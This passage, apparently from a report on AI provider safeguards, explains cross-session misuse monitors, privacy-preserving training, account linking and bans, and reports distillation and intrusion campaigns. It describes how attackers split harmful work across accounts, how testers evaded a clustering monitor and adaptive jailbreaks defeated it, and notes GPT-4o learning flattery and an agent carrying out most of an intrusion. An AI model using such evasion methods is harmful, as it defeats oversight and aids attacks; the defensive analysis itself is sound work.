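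The new system also learns from a wider group of people. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices available over 38 days, favouring those that were often free to take part. The new system used data from 17.8 million devices after about six days of uploads.

Gboard is good evidence that a product can have this protection without annoying its users. It is weaker evidence about chat assistants, because the new system has so far trained only models with at most 10 million parameters. Its guarantee also does little to limit the combined influence of a group of devices. A standard formula converts a zCDP of 0.215 to an ε of about 4.4 when δ is one in a billion, and at that level the limit for ten devices is too loose to be useful.

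### Checking the finished model

Limits on each user don't prevent a change that millions of users push for together, like the flattery GPT-4o learned, so the provider also has to examine the finished model before releasing it to everyone.

The developer can start by comparing the new model's answers with the previous version's on a fixed set of prompts that are never used for training. General benchmarks are not enough, since the attack by Hillel and colleagues changed their model's answers without noticeably affecting its benchmark scores. The tests should cover answers that someone might want to change or that would do the most harm if wrong, such as dose conversions and code that handles passwords.

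Detecting small changes in rare behaviour requires large tests. Suppose the old version writes insecure code in 1% of its answers and the new one does so in 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold, the provider needs about 43,000 answers from each version. Software can grade that many if the flaw is easy to recognise, but human experts cannot.

Developers can test for disclosure by planting invented records, known as canaries, in the training data and checking how much the model reveals about them. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* recommends this as a complement to the formal guarantee. The test can also expose software mistakes, such as failing to turn on the noise.

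In a staged release, the provider then gives the new version to a small share of users while the rest keep the old one. Gboard's trial is a good example because it measured what people did rather than how they felt. Since an average can hide harm to a few users, the provider should also check results separately for groups such as people asking about medicines.

A provider that has kept the old weights can return to the previous version if a bad update gets through. *Fast, Private, and Protected* automates this during training by going back to an earlier checkpoint when a round fails its evaluation. To recover honest contributions lost in the rollback, the provider has to retrain without the bad data, which requires records linking training examples to accounts.

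Rolling back a model doesn't recover privacy already lost. If people have used the withdrawn model and the provider trains a replacement on the same conversations, the privacy losses from both runs add up. Google's system guards against a similar problem when a server crashes. If training stops in round 206 and the last published result came from round 200, the system can resume only from round 200 or later. Resuming from an earlier round would make it publish a second noisy version of the round 200 result, and the two versions together would reveal more than either alone.

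### A separate adapter for each user

A provider can also leave the shared weights alone and train a small adapter for each user. The usual method, LoRA, keeps each large table of weights W fixed and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter for that table holds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The provider could train the doctor's adapter on how she likes her letters, and the server would load it only for her requests. If the ten accounts rewarded insecure code, they would spoil only their own adapters.

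The drawback is that a new doctor starts with an untrained adapter and doesn't benefit from her colleagues' corrections. Each adapter also needs its own training run. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) says this limits both the number of users and the speed of adaptation. An adapter may even make flattery worse for a user who rewards praise, because it learns from her ratings without other users' ratings to balance them.

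Many personalisation methods share part of the training across users to give new users a better starting point. The method in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) learns a common adapter from many users, then adjusts it for a new person after only a few interactions. The method in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) first trains on everyone's data and merges the result into the shared model, then personalises it. In both methods, one user's data can still affect another's answers through the common stage. A separate adapter therefore does not prove isolation, and the common stage needs the same caps and noise as any other shared training.

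A provider could use both kinds of training if it sorted the feedback first. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses a model to separate corrections that would help everyone, such as a fix for broken code, from personal preferences, such as a liking for bullet points. The provider could then train the user's own adapter on the preferences and the shared model on the corrections. This would keep one doctor's preferred layout out of everyone else's letters, but a false dose conversion from the ten accounts would still pass as a correction.

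## How monitors find misuse spread over many sessions

A user can split a harmful project across sessions so that each one looks ordinary. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) cites a spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out 80–90% of an intrusion over many sessions. According to the paper, existing safeguards evaluate each message on its own and keep no information from earlier sessions.

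Monitors have become good at detecting misuse within a single session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe one that reads the numbers a model computes while it works, not just its text. When the team set it to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test of agents' work. A better single-session monitor still wouldn't expose the ten accounts.

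To find misuse spread over many sessions, the provider has to compare sessions. It can analyse a large batch of stored conversations from time to time, or it can compare each request with earlier ones as it arrives. Batch analysis takes little compute and is good at revealing patterns nobody thought to look for, but an attack may be over before the next run.

### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic analyses conversations in batches. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Software turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters using k-means, which assigns each embedding to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters settle. A second model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title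 and a short description.

A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy and on a map. Staff can colour the map by features such as how fast a cluster is growing or how often a safety classifier flagged its conversations, then look more closely at anything odd.

Four layers protect privacy when Anthropic uses Clio for research. The first model leaves private details out of its answers. Clio then drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The model that writes the cluster descriptions also has instructions to omit private details, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains some. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, the team found no private information in the final clusters. Clio also sorted 19,476 invented conversations into the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000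 conversations cost about $49.

For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum cluster sizes and final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. With the research settings, Clio might discard the ten accounts' cluster for being too small. The size limit protects the privacy of a patient with a rare condition, but it can hide a careful intruder just as well. Some customers with zero data retention are excluded from the analysis altogether.

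Clio found three kinds of coordinated abuse. In the first, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed the accounts were automated and working together. In the second, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases. Several of these attempts used formats that a search for matching text would have missed, but Clio grouped them because it compares meaning.

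Anthropic also used Clio to check its single-session classifiers. For each cluster, the team compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with how worrying another model judged them to be. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements revealed errors in the classifiers. They had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about security or networking, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster does. They had often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text.

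Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can't find an isolated extreme case. Finding no suspicious cluster also doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the clusters and counts. When such studies find violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safeguards team.

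Opening the system to outsiders raised the question of how private the clusters are. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published clusters and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using a local copy of Clio, that an attacker could extract the medical history from invented patients' chats in up to 65% of cases.

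Anthropic considers this type of attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test for it, and that protection may not last if it depends on an attack being impractical. Clio has no mathematical limit on what its descriptions can reveal, so the disagreement is about how hard the attack would be in practice.

### Urania and the price of a guarantee

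*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a version with such a limit, built at Google. It applies differential privacy, which the previous section described for training, to the summaries of conversations.

Urania finds the cluster centres with a form of k-means that adds random noise. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and gives only the keywords with the highest noisy counts to the model that writes the summary. That model is never given a conversation, so a patient's name can't reach the summary just because another model failed to remove it.

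Each step that processes the conversations uses part of a privacy budget, and the parts add up to the total ε. For each total, the table shows what share of a non-private analysis's topics Urania also found.

| Setting | Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

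At an ε of 17, one conversation could in theory make a particular set of summaries about 24 million times more likely, so the guarantee means very little. At an ε of 5 the factor is about 148, which is still a loose limit, and Urania has already lost most of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Real leakage may be much smaller than these limits allow, and the researchers' own simple attack worked less well on Urania than on a system modelled on Clio.

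Another model rated the surviving summaries above the ordinary ones in 62–70% of comparisons, perhaps because working from a few keywords kept them short and focused. But when it scored each summary on its own, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Urania's privacy guarantee covers single conversations, not everything a user has written. When the paper appeared, extending the guarantee to whole users and running the system on a continuous stream of new conversations were still open problems. A stronger guarantee would make misuse harder to detect. Adding or removing one conversation can already barely change the output, so ten conversations can't change it much either, and misuse spread across ten accounts may produce only ten conversations.

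Urania is therefore better suited to studying how people use an assistant. Google has used it to study requests to create and edit images, as *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) explains. *SHIP* (2026) describes a newer system that also produces summaries with a formal guarantee, and compares it with Urania, among others.

### Comparing requests as they arrive

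To interrupt an attack, a monitor has to make its comparisons after a request arrives and before the assistant replies. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that detecting misuse split across requests requires a memory of earlier requests, but they assumed that the provider could follow each user under one stable account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* and built a monitor that compares sessions across accounts.

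When a request arrives, a single-session monitor reads it together with the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The software also computes an embedding, e, of the same text and compares it with existing clusters of requests. Each cluster j has a centre, cⱼ, and the dot product e · cⱼ is largest for the cluster whose contents are closest in meaning. If that product reaches a set threshold, the request joins the cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.

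Each cluster stores its suspicious items with their scores. The software removes exact duplicates and sorts the rest from most to least suspicious.

Most requests go no further. The software calls a second language model, the cross-session judge, only if the current request scores high but not high enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence from other sessions. The evidence is enough when the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold and several of them are individually above a minimum.

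Suppose the provider refuses any request that scores 0.8 or more, and reviews a cluster when its three highest scores add up to at least 1.2. Three of the intruder's accounts send requests that score 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50. Each score is below 0.8, but they add up to 1.25, so the judge reads all three requests and decides whether to allow the latest one.

Three requests from the software firm's security team could easily get the same scores, so summed scores can only be used to select what the judge should read. The judge is instructed to give more weight to harmful steps that recur across sessions than to repetition within a single session, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities. The instructions also include a warning that the test's policy is strict and may block legitimate defensive work.

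The clusters keep the amount of computation manageable. Suppose the provider has a million past sessions and each embedding is a list of 1,000 numbers. Comparing a new request with every past session takes about a billion multiplications. A batch analysis, which regroups all the sessions, could take around a million times as many if it compares every pair. With 10,000 clusters, the monitor needs only 10 million multiplications per request, plus a quick sort of the results.

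If there are N past sessions, M clusters and d numbers in each embedding, comparing a request with the clusters takes about dM operations, while comparing it with every past session takes about dN. The reduction grows as long as the number of sessions rises faster than the number of clusters. Each call to the judge takes far more computation than any of these comparisons, but few requests reach it.

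The drawback of this saving is that a centre is only an average, so related requests can end up in neighbouring clusters, with too little evidence in either to trigger a review. Brown and colleagues discovered this when six testers with full access to the monitor's workings spent two months trying to evade it. The final version therefore draws evidence from several nearby clusters. The testers also found that ambiguous items stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms, so the software now removes duplicates and shows the judge only the most suspicious items.

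In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught many jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's safety training), because people who write them tend to try variants across several sessions and accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Extra text within the same conversation stopped improving detection after the first few thousand tokens.

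### What the tests found

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues mixed harmful sessions into many harmless ones. The harmful sessions came from an automated system attempting 50 security exercises, where the goal is to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The harmless sessions came from public records of coding agents and web assistants. The team repeated the test five times with different harmless sessions.

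They compared the monitor with a single-session monitor that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so any difference in results came from comparing sessions. Since that model dates from April 2025, a provider using a newer model might do better with either design.

The results use two measures. Recall is the share of campaigns the monitor caught, where a campaign is all the sessions that serve one harmful aim. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

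| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Cross-session monitor | Single-session monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Caught 81.1–87.2% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 2.35–3.09% | Caught 75.0% at 2.72% |
| 100, strict setting | Caught 65.8% at 1.47% | Caught 55% at 1.47% |
| 100, sensitive setting | Caught 85.0% at 4.30% | Needed 9.01% to catch as many |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a monitor that compared sessions caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100 than a single-session monitor, without disturbing more harmless users. At the sensitive setting, it caught as many campaigns as the single-session monitor with less than half the false alarms. At the stricter setting, it still missed a third of the campaigns.

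The cross-session monitor also detected misuse sooner. At the sensitive setting, the team's measure of the slowest detections was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a single-session monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. The measure counted undetected campaigns at their full length. Even with the earlier warning, 25 steps may be enough to do damage.

Warning at the right time is hard even when all the evidence is in one session. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on divided tasks within a single session. A monitor got credit only if its first warning came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. All 17 did poorly on this measure, although many could tell harmful sessions from harmless ones when timing was ignored.

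Brown and colleagues' monitor took about as long as a single-session monitor for roughly 99% of requests. Most of the delay occurred in the remaining 1%, which had to wait for the judge.

As harmless traffic grows very large, the monitor's advantage over single-session monitoring shrinks, and its absolute performance also falls. With ten harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught as many as 87.2% of campaigns while disturbing no more than 3.09% of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations per harmful one, it caught 85.0% of campaigns but had to disturb 4.30% of harmless conversations to do so.

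Misuse spread over many sessions is hard to detect, probably in part because ordinary people also do similar things at the same time. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, gives the examples of hundreds of students with the same homework deadline and a company whose scripts send near-identical prompts from several accounts. A monitor that looks for unusual groups can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most unusual harmless group. Khilar built a monitor to detect groups of accounts copying a model by collecting its answers. Harmless groups running a set of maths questions from three or ten accounts triggered it in about 80% of weeks, as often as real copying did.

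The software firm's three hundred programmers would look like such a group every working day. The more customers like this a provider has, the more often an innocent cluster will have enough moderate scores to be sent to the judge.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce this problem with two embedding models. The researchers trained one to place requests from the same harmful project close together even when their subjects differ, such as innocent-sounding questions about two different materials. They left the other unchanged to help avoid grouping harmless users who only share a topic. TwinGate uses no account data and calls no language model for individual requests. It caught more than 76% of harmful projects with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

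That rate is much lower than the one Brown and colleagues report, but the two tests are hard to compare. Sun and colleagues used single written instructions that automated systems had split up, while Brown and colleagues used long records of agents at work. TwinGate also trained on thousands of harmful projects from the same public collections as its test cases, though not on the test cases themselves. Real campaigns may resemble its training data less than the test cases do.

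People will also change their behaviour once they know a provider compares sessions. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Brown's monitor and tested it against two automated methods that find jailbreaks by repeated attempts. The monitor cut their success rates from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. However, attackers who adapted to it could defeat it, in some tests every time, or get harmless users blocked.

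Once the judge labels a cluster harmful, the rebuilt version keeps it blocked and refuses anyone whose request later falls into it. In Brown's design, the judge evaluates the current request instead. This takes more calls, but a programmer with an innocent question may avoid a refusal.

### A hundred harmful sessions in ten million

Recall is measured per campaign, while false positives are counted per harmless conversation. A monitor catches a campaign if it refuses any one of the campaign's harmful requests, so a campaign spread over many sessions gives the monitor many chances to catch it.

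Suppose a campaign has ten sessions and the monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The monitor would therefore catch about 65% of such campaigns while missing 90% of the harmful sessions. The chance of wrongly refusing a harmless user also grows with the number of conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a programmer who has ten conversations has about a 14% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. If three hundred programmers have one conversation each, the chance that at least one of them is wrongly refused is almost 99%.

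The number of false alarms also depends on how rare misuse is, which statisticians call the base rate. As Pramod and colleagues point out, misuse is rare in real traffic but common in the collections that researchers build to study it. Suppose that a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and that the monitor keeps its false-positive rate of 1.47%. The number of harmless sessions it flags is

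0.0147 × 9,999,900 ≈ 147,000.

Even if the monitor flagged all 100 harmful sessions, only one flag in about 1,470 would be correct. If it flagged 10% of them, as in the example above, only one in about 14,700 would be. In the test, which had 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, up to 40% of the same monitor's flags could have been correct. The share is lower in the provider's traffic because harmful sessions are a thousand times rarer there.

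That is too many flags to review by hand. At five minutes each, 147,000 flags would take 12,250 hours, or a full working day for about 1,500 people. If the 10 million sessions were one day's traffic, the provider would need that many reviewers every day.

Suppose the 100 harmful sessions belong to ten campaigns. Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one would catch about two more campaigns on average (8.5 instead of 6.6), but would wrongly flag 430,000 sessions instead of 147,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what harm the campaigns could do and what happens to the people flagged. A provider might accept the extra false flags to catch attacks on hospitals if each flag caused only a few seconds' delay, but would be unlikely to accept them to catch spam.

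A somewhat better monitor won't solve the problem either. If TwinGate kept its false-positive rate of 0.2% on these sessions, it would still flag up to 20,000 harmless ones. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful sessions could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 100,000 if half its flags were to be right.

These calculations assume that the rates measured in tests hold in real traffic, but the real rates could be higher or lower. Most sessions on a general assistant are about recipes, essays and emails, which look nothing like an intrusion, so the real false-positive rate could be well below 1.47%. The coding agents in the test are closer to the difficult cases. False alarms would then fall mostly on people such as the software firm's security team, who could trigger them repeatedly while the hospital's nurses never did.

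### From a flag to a decision

Most flags will be wrong, so a flag should lead to a second check before any penalty. The judge in Brown's monitor is not that check, because the 1.47% already includes its decisions. A mistaken refusal may delay a programmer by a few minutes, but closing her account on the same evidence could stop her work altogether.

Even a fairly modest second check can help a lot. Suppose a monitor flags 147,000 harmless sessions and 60 harmful ones, and a stronger model then reviews them all, clearing 99% of the harmless sessions and keeping 90% of the harmful ones. That would leave 1,470 harmless sessions and 54 harmful ones, so about one in 28 would be harmful. People could review all of the remaining sessions in 127 hours, a day's work for about 16 reviewers.

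This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both models flag any script that scans a network, the second will confirm most of the first one's errors. The second check therefore needs better evidence, such as the full sessions instead of the extracts used in the first check, or the customer's explanation of what its security team does. It can also use earlier activity if the provider has kept it.

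Anthropic followed this principle with Clio. Authorised staff read the conversations in a suspicious cluster before deciding what to do, and the company took no automatic action based on clusters alone. Its 2026 appendix also cautions that cluster names can make ordinary behaviour sound bad, because the instructions to the model that writes them encourage it to describe harm clearly so that real problems don't go unnoticed. The model may label help with a legal question "uncredentialed legal advice", for example. Anthropic also warns that a cluster's name tends to reflect its most worrying conversations rather than its typical ones.

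For the software firm, a cluster named something like "network intrusion techniques" might contain two hundred routine security checks and three requests from the intruder. A reviewer might act against everyone in the cluster because of its name, or clear them all after reading a few typical sessions. To separate the three requests from the rest, the reviewer has to know whether the people in the cluster are working together or are strangers with similar jobs. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) adapts Brown's design to study that question. Text alone often can't answer it, so providers look for links between accounts.

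## Linking accounts and acting on what is found

Account linking means inferring that one person or group runs several accounts, using evidence such as who paid for each account, where it connects from and when it is active. A reviewer trying to separate the intruder's three requests from the software firm's two hundred can check the same evidence.

### Signals that tie accounts together

| Signal | Why it may point to one owner | Why it may mislead |
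|---|---|---|
| Payment | One card pays for several accounts | A ward manager may pay for her nurses; a fraudster may use a new virtual card each time |
| Network | Requests come from the same internet address | A university may put thousands of people behind a few addresses |
| Device | The browser settings and hardware match | A firm may issue identical laptops; software can fake a different device for each account |
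| Timing | Accounts start and stop together, or take turns | Colleagues work the same shifts, and students share deadlines |
| Text | The same unusual prompt keeps appearing | People copy prompts from forums; one person can reword a prompt many times |

Anthropic combined several of these signals when it investigated distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accounts that Anthropic traced to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical patterns at coordinated times, which suggested that somebody was dividing one large job among them. Anthropic then used metadata, the information attached to a request besides its text, to trace the accounts to particular researchers. In some investigations, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own services.

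A provider that treats one actor's accounts as separate people misses an attack divided among them. If it instead merges strangers into one actor, their harmless requests can look like parts of a plan, and it may ban them. The number of wrongly linked pairs grows quickly with the size of the merged group. Treating everyone on the hospital's network as one person would wrongly join 2,000 people, or almost two million pairs, while the intruder's ten accounts form only 45 pairs.

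Several weak signals together can be strong evidence. Suppose one pair of accounts in 100,000 has a single owner. Suppose a shared network is 200 times as common among such pairs as among other pairs, matching hours are 10 times as common, and a shared card is 5,000 times as common. If a pair shows all three signals and the signals are independent, the provider can multiply these figures, and the odds go from 100,000 to 1 against a single owner to 100 to 1 in favour.

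But the signals often aren't independent. Two nurses whose manager bought their accounts with one card probably also use the same network and work the same shifts. The calculation would give odds of 100 to 1 that they are one person, because it counts their shared workplace three times.

When software links accounts in chains, one weak link can group many unrelated users. Suppose an intruder uses ten accounts on one laptop, and one of them once connects through a hospital's guest wifi. If any shared device or network counts as a link, all ten accounts are grouped with those of the hospital's staff. The provider might then suspend the staff's accounts, or overlook the intruder because most of the group is clearly harmless. It is safer to use weak links only to choose which sessions a monitor reads together, and to require much stronger links before closing an account.

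### Three students or one person

Suppose three accounts send requests like the intruder's on the same evening, one about a login system, one about a network scan and one about an email to an IT department. The accounts could belong to three students on a security course who have divided up the topics, or to one person who will combine the answers. Suppose also that the wording, times, networks and payment details are the same in either case.

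A trio of accounts used by students and one used by an intruder differ only in what happens to the answers after they leave the service. Any rule based on the records must therefore treat them alike, however capable the model that applies it. If 99 in 100 such trios belong to students, a provider that blocks them all will block 99 groups of students for every intruder it stops.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* proves that a provider cannot tell from request records alone who pools the answers, so the provider also needs something like identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts or limits on how people can use the answers. The proof concerns attackers whose accounts have no reliable link between them. Real attackers often leave links, such as a reused payment card, and providers catch some attackers that way.

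### What it takes to open another account

The problem of one person posing as many is much older than chat assistants. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considered networks of computers that belong to strangers. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single owner can destroy it, but the copies give no protection if one owner is posing as all those machines. Douceur called this a Sybil attack and argued that it is practically always possible in a large network without a central authority to vouch for identities.

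One defence against a person opening many accounts is to make each newcomer prove that it has its own computing power, for instance by solving a puzzle. Douceur showed that someone with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants. If a cheap phone solves the puzzle in a minute, a machine 100 times as fast can open 100 accounts in that minute. Unless all participants have to solve their puzzles at the same time, the machine can open 144,000 accounts in a day. Requiring invitations from existing accounts doesn't solve the problem either. If a new account needs three invitations, a person who already has ten accounts can admit as many more as they like.

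An AI provider is better placed than Douceur's strangers, because it controls its own service and can require a passport. In practice, providers often rely on other organisations' checks, assuming that phone numbers, payment cards and home internet connections are hard to obtain in bulk. Douceur warned that unrelated changes elsewhere can undermine such checks, and gave the example of a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses.

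Sign-up checks have also been evaded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba used to copy Claude. The accounts relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections to hide its source.

Checking identity documents makes attacks harder but doesn't always work. A Russian-speaking criminal operation that Anthropic investigated had automated sign-ups on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later. It also sent victims to a fake page that relayed a real identity check, then took over the session once they had verified themselves.

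Identity checks also burden honest users. They shut out people without suitable identity documents, and someone asking about an illness or a violent partner may not want to give their name. Anthropic limits this burden by checking only accounts that show signs of abuse, such as reselling Claude or connecting from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check.

### What providers have caught

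The largest published cases of linked accounts involve distillation. Anthropic points out that a single request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts do not. The table draws on the company's reports of February and September 2026.

| Operation | What the accounts or sessions had in common | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
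| DeepSeek, February report | Payment methods, timing and traffic patterns | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Moonshot, February report | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax, February report | Metadata and infrastructure | Over 13 million exchanges, but before MiniMax released its new model |
| Alibaba, September report | A fixed prompt added to each request | Over 151 million exchanges between May and July |
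| Spying group in Hunan, September report | Tools, infrastructure and saved campaign records | About fifty organisations targeted, several breached |

Even the MiniMax campaign, which Anthropic caught while it was running, had already collected millions of answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A provider can learn a great deal about the network behind an active campaign by watching it, but the copying continues while it watches.

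Counting requests per account would have detected some of these campaigns but not others. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot later passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, which looks like ordinary use.

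Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model. One was an engineer whose requests revealed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. The requests came through fake accounts, but real people with no connection to one another had written them. A provider that treated the traffic as one person's plan would have misread it, even if it had correctly identified who ran the accounts. The customers' information had also reached a company they didn't know they were dealing with, which was a serious disclosure.

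The networks also carry traffic from several clients. Some of Alibaba's accounts handled requests from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, and an earlier network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic now tries to attribute such traffic to an organisation, so it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

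Linking sessions matters just as much when attackers use agents to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed a spying operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. By September 2026, it was finding the same methods in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

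The Hunan group in effect built its own shared memory by saving target lists, stolen logins and standing instructions, then loading them into new sessions so that its agents could continue earlier work. Investigators can also use records like these to connect sessions, because a stolen password or a target list is much more distinctive than a question about network scanning. But one of the group's automated searches for security flaws had run for at least a month, and the group had also taken student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

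Stolen keys create the opposite problem, because the provider has to separate two users inside one account. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on exposed API keys, rotating between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks. If a thief used the hospital's key this way, closing the account would stop the thief but also cut off two thousand staff.

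OpenAI also bans accounts in groups. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), also from OpenAI, covers a cluster that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel.

These reports are good evidence that joining sessions finds real operations, but they can't show what share of operations it finds. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable, and nobody can count the campaigns that went unnoticed. The same limit applies to Anthropic's analysis of the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out more by how they coordinate their tools than by their technical skill,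 but it could only study the attackers it had caught.

A provider could estimate how many campaigns it misses with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose its automated monitors find 40 campaigns, and investigators working separately find 30, including 12 that the monitors also found. The monitors caught 40% of the campaigns the investigators found. If they caught the same share of all campaigns, there are 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different campaigns, so both methods missed about 42. This estimate assumes that campaigns that evade one method are no more likely than others to evade the second. Careful attackers may evade both, in which case the true number is higher.

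### Review, bans and appeals

After an automated flag, OpenAI reviews the context, because a worrying signal detected by software may not show what the user meant. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, pass it on for more detailed human review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

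Extending a ban to linked accounts increases the risk of banning an unrelated person. Suppose the provider bans one account and nine others linked to it, and each link has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine are right is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so more than a third of such bans would include at least one unrelated person's account.

A wrongly linked nurse also can't defend prompts she didn't write. To appeal effectively, she needs to know that the provider banned her because it linked her to someone else. But if the provider discloses which signal created the link, real intruders also learn what to change next time. A reasonable compromise is to tell her that she was banned because of a link and let her prove who she is, without revealing the signal.

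Some professionals need help that a general filter would block, so providers offer them verified access. These programmes attract impostors. Anthropic has tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used those routes most often. Criminals have also targeted companies that already have special access. One operation attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

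A real credential doesn't prove good intentions either. One of the Hunan operators had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing at another. In a separate case, an attacker who had broken into and extorted two companies claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them. Verified access should therefore be tied to a specific task as well as a person. The software firm's security team could list the networks it has permission to test, and the provider could relax its filter for those networks only.

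### The two accounts in the Tumbler Ridge case

Referring a user to the police is the most serious step a provider can take, and the best-known dispute about it also involves a failure to link accounts. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the shooter's accounts in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the first account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not tell the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return missed her second account. The company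 discovered that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

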